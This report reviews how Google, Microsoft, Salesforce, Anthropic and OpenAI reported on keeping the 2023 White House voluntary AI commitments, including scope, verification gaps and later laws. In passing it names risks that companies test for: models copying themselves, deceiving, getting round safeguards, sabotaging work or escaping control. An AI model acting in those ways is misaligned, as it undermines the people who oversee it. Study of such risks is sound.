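# Companies' self-reported progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments

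## What did the companies promise, and did they have to report on it?

The White House Voluntary AI Commitments are eight pledges about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies, the signatories, made them to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The pledges are not law and carry no penalties, and they are separate from the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The government assigned no one to check whether the companies kept the pledges, so much of the evidence comes from self-reports, which are the companies' own statements about how they are keeping them, whether published unprompted or given in reply to a question.

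The companies signed in three rounds. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced the first seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It added eight more on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed on 26 July 2024. The first seven included most of the firms then able to build the most capable general-purpose models. The September group was more mixed, and some signatories largely do not develop models, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive outside study of the pledges.

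### The eight commitments

The White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the pledges, paraphrased below, under three headings.

Safety

1. Companies will red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a model to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. The testers should look hard at biological, chemical and radiological risks, at hacking ability, at what a model can do once it has access to tools and other systems, at whether it can copy itself, and at bias and discrimination.
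2. Companies will share information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They will set up or join a forum that works on common safety standards.

Security

3. Companies will protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model. Only staff who need the weights for their work should have access, and each company should run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning people within the company who might steal or leak them.
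4. Companies will encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, through contests, prizes or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws).

Trust

5. Companies will give people a way to tell that AI made a picture, video or sound. They can use provenance, a record of where the file came from, or watermarking, a signal hidden in the content itself. They will also build tools for checking whether a given item came from their own system.
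6. Companies will publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. Such a report usually takes the form of a system card, also called a model card: a document that comes out with a model and describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Companies will give priority to research on the harm AI can do to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. They will also strengthen their trust and safety teams and protect children.
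8. Companies will build advanced AI to help with large problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, and will support education about AI for students, workers and citizens.

Some of these commitments are narrower than they look. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Ee and O'Brien wrote for the research group GovAI, points out that the watermarking pledge leaves out text, although the White House's public summary referred to AI-generated content in general. It also notes that companies promised to red-team their models without promising that bad results would stop a release. The third commitment protects weights only until a company decides to publish them. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, the center's Paul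 Scharre called this freedom to release weights a "gaping hole." Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download only days before, and a version without safeguards was online within a day.

### Which models count

The July and September texts both contain a scope clause that limits the pledges that mention particular models. In practice, it limits the pledges on red-teaming, weight security, flaw reporting, watermarking and model reports. It does not limit the pledges on information sharing, societal research or large problems.

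The July and September 2023 versions of the commitments set different thresholds for which models they cover. In July, the companies' promises covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", meaning the best models that anyone had released. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as part of that frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers only models more powerful overall than the most advanced model that the company itself has produced.

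Google signed in July 2023, so its models are compared with those of the whole industry. It advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March 2025, as leading common benchmarks by wide margins, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) accordingly put the model "almost certainly" in scope. On that view, Google owed a report under commitment six. If the model had beaten all of Google's earlier models but trailed OpenAI's best, Google would have owed nothing under the July text but would still have owed a report under the September text, which compares a model only with the company's own.

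(Google had in fact released the model without a system card. It called the charge of having broken its commitments "inaccurate", and then published a six-page card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. The text sets no deadline for these reports, which gives Google at least an arguable defence.)

Oddly, this leaves the companies closest to the frontier with the narrower obligation. Cohere, for example, has to report on a model that would have been exempt if Meta had built it. Senator Mark Warner had already objected to the narrow scope in a letter of 24 July 2023, which his office published in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He argued that weaker models are also open to misuse and, because more people use them, can produce the most frequent cases of it. In August, Warner (2023) wrote to the signatories' chief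 executives, asking them to extend all the commitments to their less capable models. The September wording partly meets that request, but nothing in the September announcement applies it to the first seven companies.

The meaning of "current" in the July text is also unclear. If it means July 2023, every later model better than GPT-4 is in scope, which by now would include many small, cheap ones. If it means the day of each release, which is how Fortune read it and probably the more natural reading, a company whose models are always second-best would never have to report on them. The September clause refers to the best model a company has "produced", not released, so read literally, a company with a stronger model in-house could release a weaker one that falls outside the scope.

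The September text is softer in other places. Companies promise to red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. They promise to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the preamble recognises that different companies have different responsibilities. The White House announced that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments" but did not specify which version.

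### No duty to report on compliance

Neither text obliges a company to tell anyone whether it is keeping the commitments.

Commitment six calls for public reports on companies' models, not on their progress in keeping the commitments. The reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Under commitment one, companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. A company could do all of this for every release without revealing who can access its model weights, whether it has an insider-threat programme, or what it has told the government, because it promised to act on those matters but not to publish anything about them. Wang and colleagues, whose study relied on public documents, acknowledge that a company may be keeping a pledge without leaving any public evidence.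 A signatory's silence is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise, though it also leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

No one set up a body to check whether the companies kept their pledges. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that on the day of the announcement the White House could give no timeline for self-reporting or external checks. It also found no measures for judging whether the companies had met their pledges. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the pledges, and that legislation was also needed. NPR's story, which ran as Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account.

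People pointed this out at once. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, asked for target dates, interim reports, independent audits and monitoring. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, wanted a way for companies to prove they had done enough, especially on security, where a company can act on paper without doing much to reduce the risk. The September text, announced about seven weeks after these comments, includes none of these measures. Two years later, Wang and colleagues were still making the quite modest recommendation that companies publish what they have done about each commitment six months after making it.

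Companies that chose to report could also choose the format. They could write a commitment-by-commitment report, which lists the pledges and describes what the company did under each, or a combined report, which is arranged by theme and covers several pledges or a whole company programme at once. Outside readers can spot gaps much more easily in a commitment-by-commitment report.

### The promised update at the end of 2023

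The closest thing to a reporting duty is in a list of fourteen promises that Microsoft (2023) drew up in addition to the eight commitments, dated 19 July 2023, two days before the White House announcement. Under the second item, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI would work with the White House and other federal agencies to find or create a forum to recommend standards for evaluating new safety and security issues and for reducing large-scale risks. The standards would be precise enough for third parties to assess independently. At the end of 2023, the four companies would update the White House on their progress towards those standards and their plans for continuing. Another of the fourteen promises is an annual transparency report.

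This falls short of a duty to report on compliance. The update was to cover standards, which relate mainly to the second commitment, and the companies promised it to the White House, not the public. Three of the first seven signatories were not involved.

On 26 July, the same four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, best practices and information sharing (OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). No public record of the update to the White House has turned up. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, a progress document from later in 2023, describes the Forum as a place to develop standards and benchmarks but does not mention an update. Neither does OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, which reprints the eight commitments.

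The closest public document is the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), by its executive director, Chris Meserole. He reported that the Forum was setting up workstreams with its four members to develop shared best practices and standards, and had announced an initial $10 million for an independent safety research fund. The review contains no recommended standards and no reference to the White House. The Forum's brief on early best practices for safety evaluations is dated 31 July 2024, so there may have been little to report at the end of 2023. It is quite possible that the companies briefed officials in private, which would have kept the promise as Microsoft worded it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

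### How long the commitments last

In the same sentence in both texts, the companies state that they "intend" to stand by the commitments until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" take effect. Nobody is assigned to decide when a regulation is similar enough, and the sentence does not specify a country, so a foreign law such as the European Union's AI Act could arguably count. Morar and Trivedi warned in 2023 that American legislation might take a long time.

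President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 was the first plausible source of a duty to report on the commitments. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying the July commitments, which was partly true for testing. The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies notify the government about products that could pose major risks and share their red-teaming results before release. Zients told NPR that companies could not "grade their own homework", in an interview carried by the radio station WFDD (2023). But the red-teaming results went to the government, and the reporting duty did not cover all the commitments. The White House evidently did not think the order had replaced the pledges, since it signed up Apple nine months later.

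President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. That ended the order's legal requirements but did not cancel the commitments, which, as Wang and colleagues note, were never undone. The companies had made their promises before the order existed, and the promises did not depend on it. If anything, the repeal removed the federal measure that could most plausibly have superseded them. Its nearest successor, the 2026 federal framework for the most advanced models, is voluntary, and the government has kept it private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. An unpublished voluntary framework seems unlikely to count as a regulation that has come into force.

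## What did Google, Microsoft and Salesforce report?

Google wrote a report covering the commitments one by one in 2023, and Salesforce did the same in 2024. Microsoft publishes a combined report every year, a promise it made separately from the eight commitments.

### Google's 2023 report

In *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, Google lists what it had done about the commitments, in order. Red-teaming has the longest list of any single commitment. Google held a company-wide "Hack-AI-thon", where hundreds of its security and safety experts had over 2,600 "safety-focused conversations" with a language model. It also invited 30 "Bug Hunters", its name for people who look for flaws in its products for rewards, to test its public AI products alongside the hacking conference DEF CON. At the conference, Google took part in a White House-sponsored event where over 2,000 people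 tested leading language models. The other two entries are a new AI Red Team and continuing tests of major generative AI products.

These entries contain little information about safety. Google reports that "hundreds" of experts had 2,600 conversations with a model, but it does not name the model or say how many of the conversations got it to produce something harmful. The failure rate would be 1% if 26 did and 50% if 1,300 did, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards worked well or barely worked. The only result Google gives is that the event "helped us further enhance the safety and security of the technology", which could be true at either rate.

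The list also leaves out much of what commitment one covers, including tests for biological, chemical or radiological risks and for whether a model can copy itself. Google may have run such tests, since its DeepMind researchers had published methods for evaluating dangerous abilities that year. But Google gives no test results in the report and does not admit to falling short on any commitment.

Google also combined commitments three (protecting model weights) and four (rewarding outsiders who report flaws) into one list of four entries. Two of these, a wider bug bounty and a hacking contest, belong to commitment four. The only entries left to cover model weights are a general security framework and some unfinished tools. No entry describes an insider-threat programme.

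Commitment six calls for reports on models, but Google's list does not name one. The gap is easy to miss because commitments six, seven and eight share another list. Google wrote that it was regularly publishing reports on what its models can do and where they fall short, but the latest example it gave was a report on the company's practices, a midyear update on the AI Principles, the ethical guidelines it adopted in 2018.

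Google wrote that it had paid security researchers over $12 million in 2022 for finding flaws in its products. That total covers Google products generally, but it is easy to mistake for AI bounties because the same entry says Google had widened its bug bounty to reward people who find flaws in AI systems. Google gives no figure for AI bounties alone. The report also mentions $20 million in prize money for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The contestants use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which is useful but has little to do with finding flaws in Google's AI.

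### Did the pledge cause any of this?

Google's report contains few dates, but several of its main entries can be dated using its links and two of the company's annual reports on responsible AI, *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) and *End-to-end responsibility* (2024).

| What Google listed | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over $12 million in rewards for flaws in Google products | 3 and 4 | 2022 |
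| Plans for watermarking, announced at its I/O conference | 5 | May 2023 |
| *Google signs the commitments* | | *21 July 2023* |
| Launch of the Frontier Model Forum | 2 | 26 July 2023 |
| Testing events at DEF CON | 1 | August 2023 |
| Joining the DARPA contest | 3 and 4 | August 2023 |
| Disclosure rule for election advertisements | 5 | September 2023 |

The pledge cannot have caused the first two. For commitment eight, Google listed projects on breast cancer, floods and protein structures, and said it had "long supported" this work. It did not date the Hack-AI-thon or the founding of the AI Red Team.

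An action that came after the pledge may still have had other causes. The DEF CON event drew over 2,000 people about three weeks after the signing, so the organisers must have planned it well before, and Google had probably agreed to take part before the signing. The election rule requires advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content, and Google had an obvious reason to want such a rule before the 2024 elections. The rule applies to content that advertisers make, whereas commitment five is about content from the company's own systems. The Frontier Model Forum is the most likely of the three to have resulted from the pledge, because commitment two calls for a forum of this kind. But its four founders launched it five days after signing, so they must have agreed on it while they were still negotiating the pledge.

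Google could still have kept its commitments, because they do not require companies to start anything new. A company that was already red-teaming its models can comply by continuing to do so. Google openly said it was building on work it had begun in 2014. But the older an entry is, the less evidence it provides about whether the pledge changed what Google did.

Google started work on watermarking, a promise that largely matched its existing plans. It announced those plans in May 2023, then listed a beta version of SynthID, its tool for putting hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, as progress on commitment five. The beta covered only images, and only a limited number of Google's cloud platform customers could use it. Google's 2023 annual update mentions the customer limit, but the report on the commitments does not.

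### Salesforce's white paper

Salesforce published a white paper on its progress in September 2024, a year after signing. Its summary, *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024), has a separate entry for each of the eight commitments, an improvement on Google's merged lists.

Under commitment one, Salesforce reports 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, and says this work led to a 35% reduction in "toxic, biased, or unsafe outputs" in a marketing feature. This claim is more useful than any in Google's 2023 report because it is about what happened to a product after testing. However, the summary does not identify the feature, the test questions, or the people or software that judged the answers, and it does not give the starting rate. A 35% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 13%, which would still leave about one answer in eight bad, or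 a fall from 0.2% to 0.13%. The figure also depends heavily on whether the testers were trying to provoke bad answers or sampling ordinary use.

Some of the other entries do not match the commitments they are filed under. The clearest example is Salesforce's entry for commitment five, on telling people when AI made a picture, video or sound. Its heading repeats the commitment, but the text describes over 350 ethics reviews of Salesforce's products, which led to over 100 "trust patterns", or standard safeguards. It does not mention watermarks, provenance or any other way to identify AI-generated content. Perhaps Salesforce had little to report because it mostly sells business software rather than image generators, but saying so would have been more informative.

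Salesforce's entry on information sharing has a similar problem. The company cites more than 20 public articles on using AI ethically and some customer guides. Commitment two is about warning others of specific dangers, and an article on ethical AI is a weak form of that at best. Under commitment six, Salesforce mentions model cards for "a number of" its predictive models but none for generative ones. Under commitment three, it describes general security measures but not who can access its model weights.

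Salesforce also reports spending more than $18.9 million on bug bounties. Like Google's $12 million, this covers flaws across the company's technology, not specifically in AI, and the summary does not give the period of the spending. Salesforce does date its ethics reviews and articles to the past year, after it had signed the pledge, but it does not claim that it did them because of the pledge.

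### Microsoft's extra promises

When the White House announced the pledge, Microsoft endorsed all eight commitments and said it was "independently committing to several others" (Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*). Its list of fourteen promises repeats some of the White House text but also goes well beyond it. The list includes the promised forum and the annual transparency report.

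Several of Microsoft's promises are more precise than the matching White House commitments. Microsoft promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team high-risk systems before release. For any highly capable model it trained itself, it would use testers from outside the company and write a safety plan before training began. It also promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and to confirm this in customer contracts. For advanced models that control critical infrastructure, Microsoft would build in "safety brakes" so that the system could disengage if it began to behave in unintended ways.

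Other promises are about public policy. Microsoft said it would support government licensing of highly capable models, rules requiring AI providers to know who their customers are, and a national register of high-risk AI systems. It could keep its promises to support these policies even if the government adopted none of them.

Microsoft also relied on OpenAI, another signatory, for part of its compliance. It sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and promised to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results and use OpenAI's system cards for those models. This is reasonable, since OpenAI built the models, but the quality of Microsoft's evidence on commitments one and six therefore depended partly on what OpenAI chose to publish.

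Microsoft expected to be attaching provenance records to images from Designer and Bing Image Creator by the end of 2023. It had announced this plan at its developer conference in May, before it made the pledge. Google's watermarking plan also predated its pledge.

### The May 2024 transparency report

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report on 1 May 2024. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, described the report as part of Microsoft's commitments after signing the White House agreement. JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report* said it followed the July 2023 meeting with President Biden.

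Microsoft's *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts* calls the company's decision to publish an annual report "a step that reached beyond" the White House commitments. Appel (2024) reported it the same way in Compliance Week. Microsoft had promised a report on how it governs AI, with case studies, not one that went through the eight commitments. The report's existence therefore shows that Microsoft kept one of its own promises, but readers have to work out for themselves which parts bear on the White House commitments.

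Nguyen reports that Microsoft's responsible AI team grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023. Commitment seven is to strengthen trust and safety teams, and this growth came straight after the pledge, but Microsoft was also releasing many new AI products at the time and would have needed more reviewers anyway. Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report* cites the report's figure that nearly 70% of the cases that went through the company's "Sensitive Uses" programme in 2023, which gives extra scrutiny to uses of AI that could cause injury or affect people's rights, concerned generative AI.

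The most widely quoted number is Microsoft's 30 responsible AI tools, which have over 100 features. They help customers build their own AI products more safely, which is worthwhile but isn't part of any of the eight commitments. The number also doesn't measure how well Microsoft tested its own models.

### The later reports

Google and Microsoft mentioned the White House commitments less over time. Google's 2023 annual update names them in its introduction and links to a document about them. Its May 2024 report mentions them once in passing, in a sentence about working with governments. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and *Progress Report* (2026) do not name them. The foreword of Microsoft's 2024 report mentions the commitments only to say that the report goes beyond them. The foreword and key takeaways of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) do not mention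 them, and its contents page lists no chapter on them.

Google arranged its 2025 report around the four headings of the NIST framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means identifying risks, measuring means testing for them, and managing means reducing them. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also has chapters on mapping, measuring and managing. This structure is a sensible way to describe a company's process, but it makes the White House commitments harder to follow. In 2023, readers could find Google's bug bounty under commitment four. The 2025 report lists the reward programmes in a sentence about external red-teaming, without giving a dollar amount.

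The evidence became more specific in some respects. Google reported in February 2025 that its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for harmful outputs, had conducted over 150 exercises. A year later it reported over 350 in 2025 alone. The 2025 report cites an outside assessment that rated Google's cloud AI "mature" in its readiness for the NIST framework and for an international standard on managing AI. By 2026 Google was also naming outside organisations that had tested its models. For Gemini 3, these included the evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and Google gave the UK government's AI Security Institute early access. This is an advance on 2023 because outsiders can at least ask a named evaluator what it tested.

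Microsoft reported that between July 2025 and June 2026 it supported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

These numbers measure effort, and they are hard to compare. Salesforce reported 21 red-teaming exercises, Google 350 and Microsoft 100 "operations", but none of the companies gives their size or length alongside the figure. An exercise could take one person an afternoon or a team a month. Microsoft's headline figures also do not show how many of the 2,500 reviews delayed or stopped a release, which would be a much better test of whether the reviews matter.

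Google's annual reports describe how much testing the company did but still include few results. In its 2025 report, Google wrote that its Gemma models, which anyone can download, scored "within acceptable thresholds" on tests for child safety, memorised personal data and large-scale harms, among others, but it did not give the thresholds. In 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 had made "specific gains" in resisting misuse for cyberattacks, without specifying the gains. It does link to a model card and a separate safety report on Gemini 3, and such documents are probably the right place for detailed results.

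Google's later reports add more to its 2023 claims on watermarking than in any other area. By May 2024 it had extended its SynthID watermark from images and audio to video and to text, which commitment five doesn't cover. In 2025 it announced a portal where people can scan uploaded files for the watermark, and it built a similar check for images and videos into the Gemini app. Commitment five calls for such tools, and people can test the one in Gemini themselves rather than rely on Google's account.

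## What did Anthropic and OpenAI report?

Anthropic and OpenAI, like Microsoft, each report on more than one set of pledges together. Anthropic's web page about its voluntary commitments covers the White House commitments and several other pledges. OpenAI published a progress update in February 2025 that covers pledges from two international summits but does not name the White House commitments.

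### How Anthropic's page works

Anthropic launched the page in November 2024 as part of its Transparency Hub, a section of its website about its safety practices. According to Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, the page covered 72 promises Anthropic had made over the previous 16 months. Anthropic asked other AI companies for feedback, and one of its executives described the page as the possible start of an industry standard.

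An archived version dated 19 November 2024 has fifteen general themes, from risk identification to AI education, and separate sections on sexual abuse imagery, elections and extremist content. Most themes have a short description or a list of practices, followed by a "Related Commitments" line that names the relevant pledges. A list of all eight pledges comes at the end.

Anthropic says it chose this layout because the pledges overlap considerably. They do, and the layout avoids describing the same bug bounty under eight different pledges. But Anthropic lists whole pledges without specifying which part of each the practices are meant to fulfil, so gaps are harder to spot than in Google's or Salesforce's reports.

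The White House commitments are the hardest to trace. They are fourth in the list of eight pledges, but they are the only ones that don't appear in any of the 19 "Related Commitments" lines. The same is true of the version dated 28 August 2025.

This matters less than it might because another of the pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, includes a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made that pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Anthropic's entries on the Seoul pledge are therefore often relevant to the White House commitments too, but readers have to know both texts to see the connection.

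### Which claims can readers check?

The August 2025 version gives no test results of its own, so its value as evidence depends on the sources it links to. The outside evaluators it names are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The table lists Anthropic's main claims in that version.

| Commitment | Anthropic's claim | Link provided |
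|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Staff and outsiders test for deception, misuse and ways round safeguards | Only to its rules for users |
| 1. Red-teaming | Outside evaluators have tested its models | None |
| 2. Information sharing | It is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum | The Forum's website |
| 4. Flaw reporting | It has bug bounties and a public disclosure policy | Both |
| 5. Marking AI content | It keeps up with work on watermarking | None |
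| 6. Model reports | It publishes a system card with each new model family | A system card |

The claims about flaw reporting are the easiest to check, since anyone can read the disclosure policy and use it. Anthropic's membership in the Forum is also easy to confirm, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has warned anyone about a particular danger.

The lack of links to outside evaluations is a bigger problem, because those evaluations are the best evidence that someone other than Anthropic has examined its models. Anthropic names the testers but doesn't link to their findings, even when they are public, such as NIST's November 2024 account of British and American government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

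Even a working link may not confirm much. Anthropic reports that it has met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the link leads to a description of the standard, not to Anthropic's certificate. Anthropic keeps compliance documents on a separate site, its Trust Center. In its responses on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, collected in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Anthropic answers a privacy question by referring readers to its own voluntary commitments page. Wang and colleagues argue that companies' disclosures about their commitments should be verifiable, but citing one self-report in another doesn't help readers verify either.

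The page's wording is also noncommittal. It introduces nine methods of assessing risk, including red-teaming and testing before release, with the phrase "we may employ the following techniques". Read literally, this is not a claim that Anthropic has used all nine on any model. Anthropic also promised less in the August 2025 version than in the archived one, though the changes may be routine edits. The archived version said that Anthropic works with outside evaluators, which became "have worked with". Under information sharing, an initiative to fund outside evaluations became a statement that Anthropic "may fund" them, although the initiative still appeared under another theme.

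Anthropic is more direct about watermarking, explaining that Claude does not produce images. Claude does produce speech, and commitment five covers audio, but the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so the commitment probably requires little of Anthropic.

### The 2025 removal

By early March 2025, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its page. The deleted material included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The separate White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse remained on the page.

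Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project on X that the deletion was not "a change in substance", that Anthropic was working on a fix, and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional. In the words it quotes, Clark doesn't quite say this, and he doesn't explain how the removal happened.

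The public evidence does not show what Anthropic's motive was, or whether it had one. The deletion may have been political, since it came after President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January. But Anthropic kept the commitments on sexual abuse imagery, which also came from Biden's White House, and a company trying to erase its ties with that administration would presumably have deleted both sets. Work on bias, however, had become much more politically contentious than work against abuse imagery.

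Anthropic had restored the commitments by 28 August 2025. The archived version also lists them, but it doesn't show when Anthropic restored them. It is dated 19 November 2024 but describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. Anthropic must have edited the page without changing the date, so the copy could be from shortly before the commitments were removed or from after they were restored.

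No copy clearly from before the removal has turned up, so it is hard to tell exactly what Anthropic deleted. The 16 months that Swift mentions go back to July 2023, when Anthropic signed the White House commitments, which suggests that those commitments were among the original 72 promises. The page was previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". Its "Related Commitments" lines may once have named the White House commitments, and Anthropic may have restored only the entry in the list. That would explain why no theme refers to them, but the lines may also never have named them.

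Anthropic now offers archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, which should make a silent deletion easier to spot.

### The July 2026 version

The version of 23 July 2026 is longer, and its most useful addition is a series of Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They explain how Anthropic's models could cause serious harm, what the company is doing to prevent it, and why it decided to keep developing and releasing them. Anthropic shares the reports with its board and says that independent outsiders can review them.

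The reports come from the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls them valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if risks became too high, which GovAI thought made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

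Other changes are smaller. Earlier versions described Anthropic's bug bounties as covering flaws in the models. They now cover its "classifier systems", the filters that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. The heading on cybersecurity no longer mentions insider threats. On watermarking, Anthropic now writes that it is "preparing for compliance with applicable laws".

The "Related Commitments" lines include some newer pledges, such as one from the Trusted Tech Alliance, but still not the 2023 White House commitments. The August 2025 version is the latest known to include the White House commitments in its list of pledges.

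### OpenAI's February 2025 update

OpenAI wrote *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* for the AI summit in Paris. It covers the pledges from the earlier summits at Bletchley (November 2023) and Seoul.

Even so, some of the text was probably written with the White House commitments in mind. OpenAI describes its system cards in almost the same words as commitment six, including limitations with "implications for the domains of appropriate use". It then lists the cards it had published "since signing the voluntary commitments", starting with those for the image generator DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features. OpenAI released both before the Bletchley summit, so it was presumably counting from the White House signing in July 2023.

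Commitment six is also the easiest part of the update to check, because OpenAI links to system cards for six products. The links don't show whether the cards came out on time. The GPT-4o card is from August 2024, about three months after people could first use the model. OpenAI also promised a card for its deep research tool before it would "expand access", so some people already had the tool without one. The White House text sets no deadline, but a report on a model's limits is much less useful to people who have been relying on the model for months.

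OpenAI provides better evidence of outside testing than Anthropic does. It names two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and reports that the US and UK government institutes tested its o1-preview and o1 models. It links to NIST's announcement of the o1 evaluation, so readers can compare the company's account with the government's.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had products that clearly fell under commitment five. It reports attaching provenance records to all DALL-E 3 images and to videos from Sora, its video generator, and watermarking the output of Voice Engine, a voice model then in limited testing. OpenAI acknowledges that the records don't help if users deliberately remove them. It also had an image detector, the kind of checking tool the commitment calls for, which was available for testing through a programme for researchers. Google's later check in the Gemini app is open to far more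 people.

On information sharing, the second commitment, OpenAI links to four reports from 2024 about misuse of its models, including by state-backed hackers and a covert Iranian influence operation. These reports are much closer to what the commitment describes than Salesforce's articles on ethical AI are.

The White House commitments do not require companies to withhold a model because of bad test results, but OpenAI set itself such a rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI scored models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. A committee of its board could also delay a release. The update gives no model's score or example of a delay, so readers cannot tell whether the rule ever changed a decision.

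### Reports that the law requires

The companies published some of their newer reports to meet legal requirements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

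Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and the risk of AI sabotaging people's work or escaping their control. Anthropic keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for practices that it considers wise but the law does not require. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, also in response to SB 53 and other rules.

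A legal duty makes it harder for a company to stop reporting. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that if the law required such disclosures, companies could not withdraw them as their models became more powerful. Anthropic published it in July 2025, a few months after the White House commitments disappeared from the company's page.

SB 53 is narrower than the White House commitments because it is mainly about catastrophic risks. A company could comply fully with it and do nothing under commitments seven and eight.

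### Have these laws ended the commitments?

The commitments were to last until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" took effect, which has arguably now happened. California's SB 53 is binding and covers testing for dangerous abilities, securing model weights and publishing reports on models, which are central to commitments one, three and six. The commitments do not specify whose rules count, so the European Union's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, may count too. California has another law on marking AI-generated images, video and sound. Together, these laws cover most of the commitments that involve specific models.

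The argument against is stronger. SB 53 contains no general duty to reward outsiders for finding flaws, conduct research on bias or build AI for social benefit, so it leaves much of the pledge uncovered. The companies also made their promises to the federal government, so the clause is more naturally read as referring to federal rules. A middle position is that each commitment lapses once a law covers it, which would release companies from parts of commitments one, three and six. But the clause refers to the commitments as a whole and offers little support for ending them one at a time.

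Federal AI rules do not seem close. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary pledge with the Trump administration, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All but xAI had also made the earlier White House commitments. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the new pledge as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. The pledge is voluntary and has no announced means of enforcement, so it can hardly count as the regulation that would end the earlier commitments.

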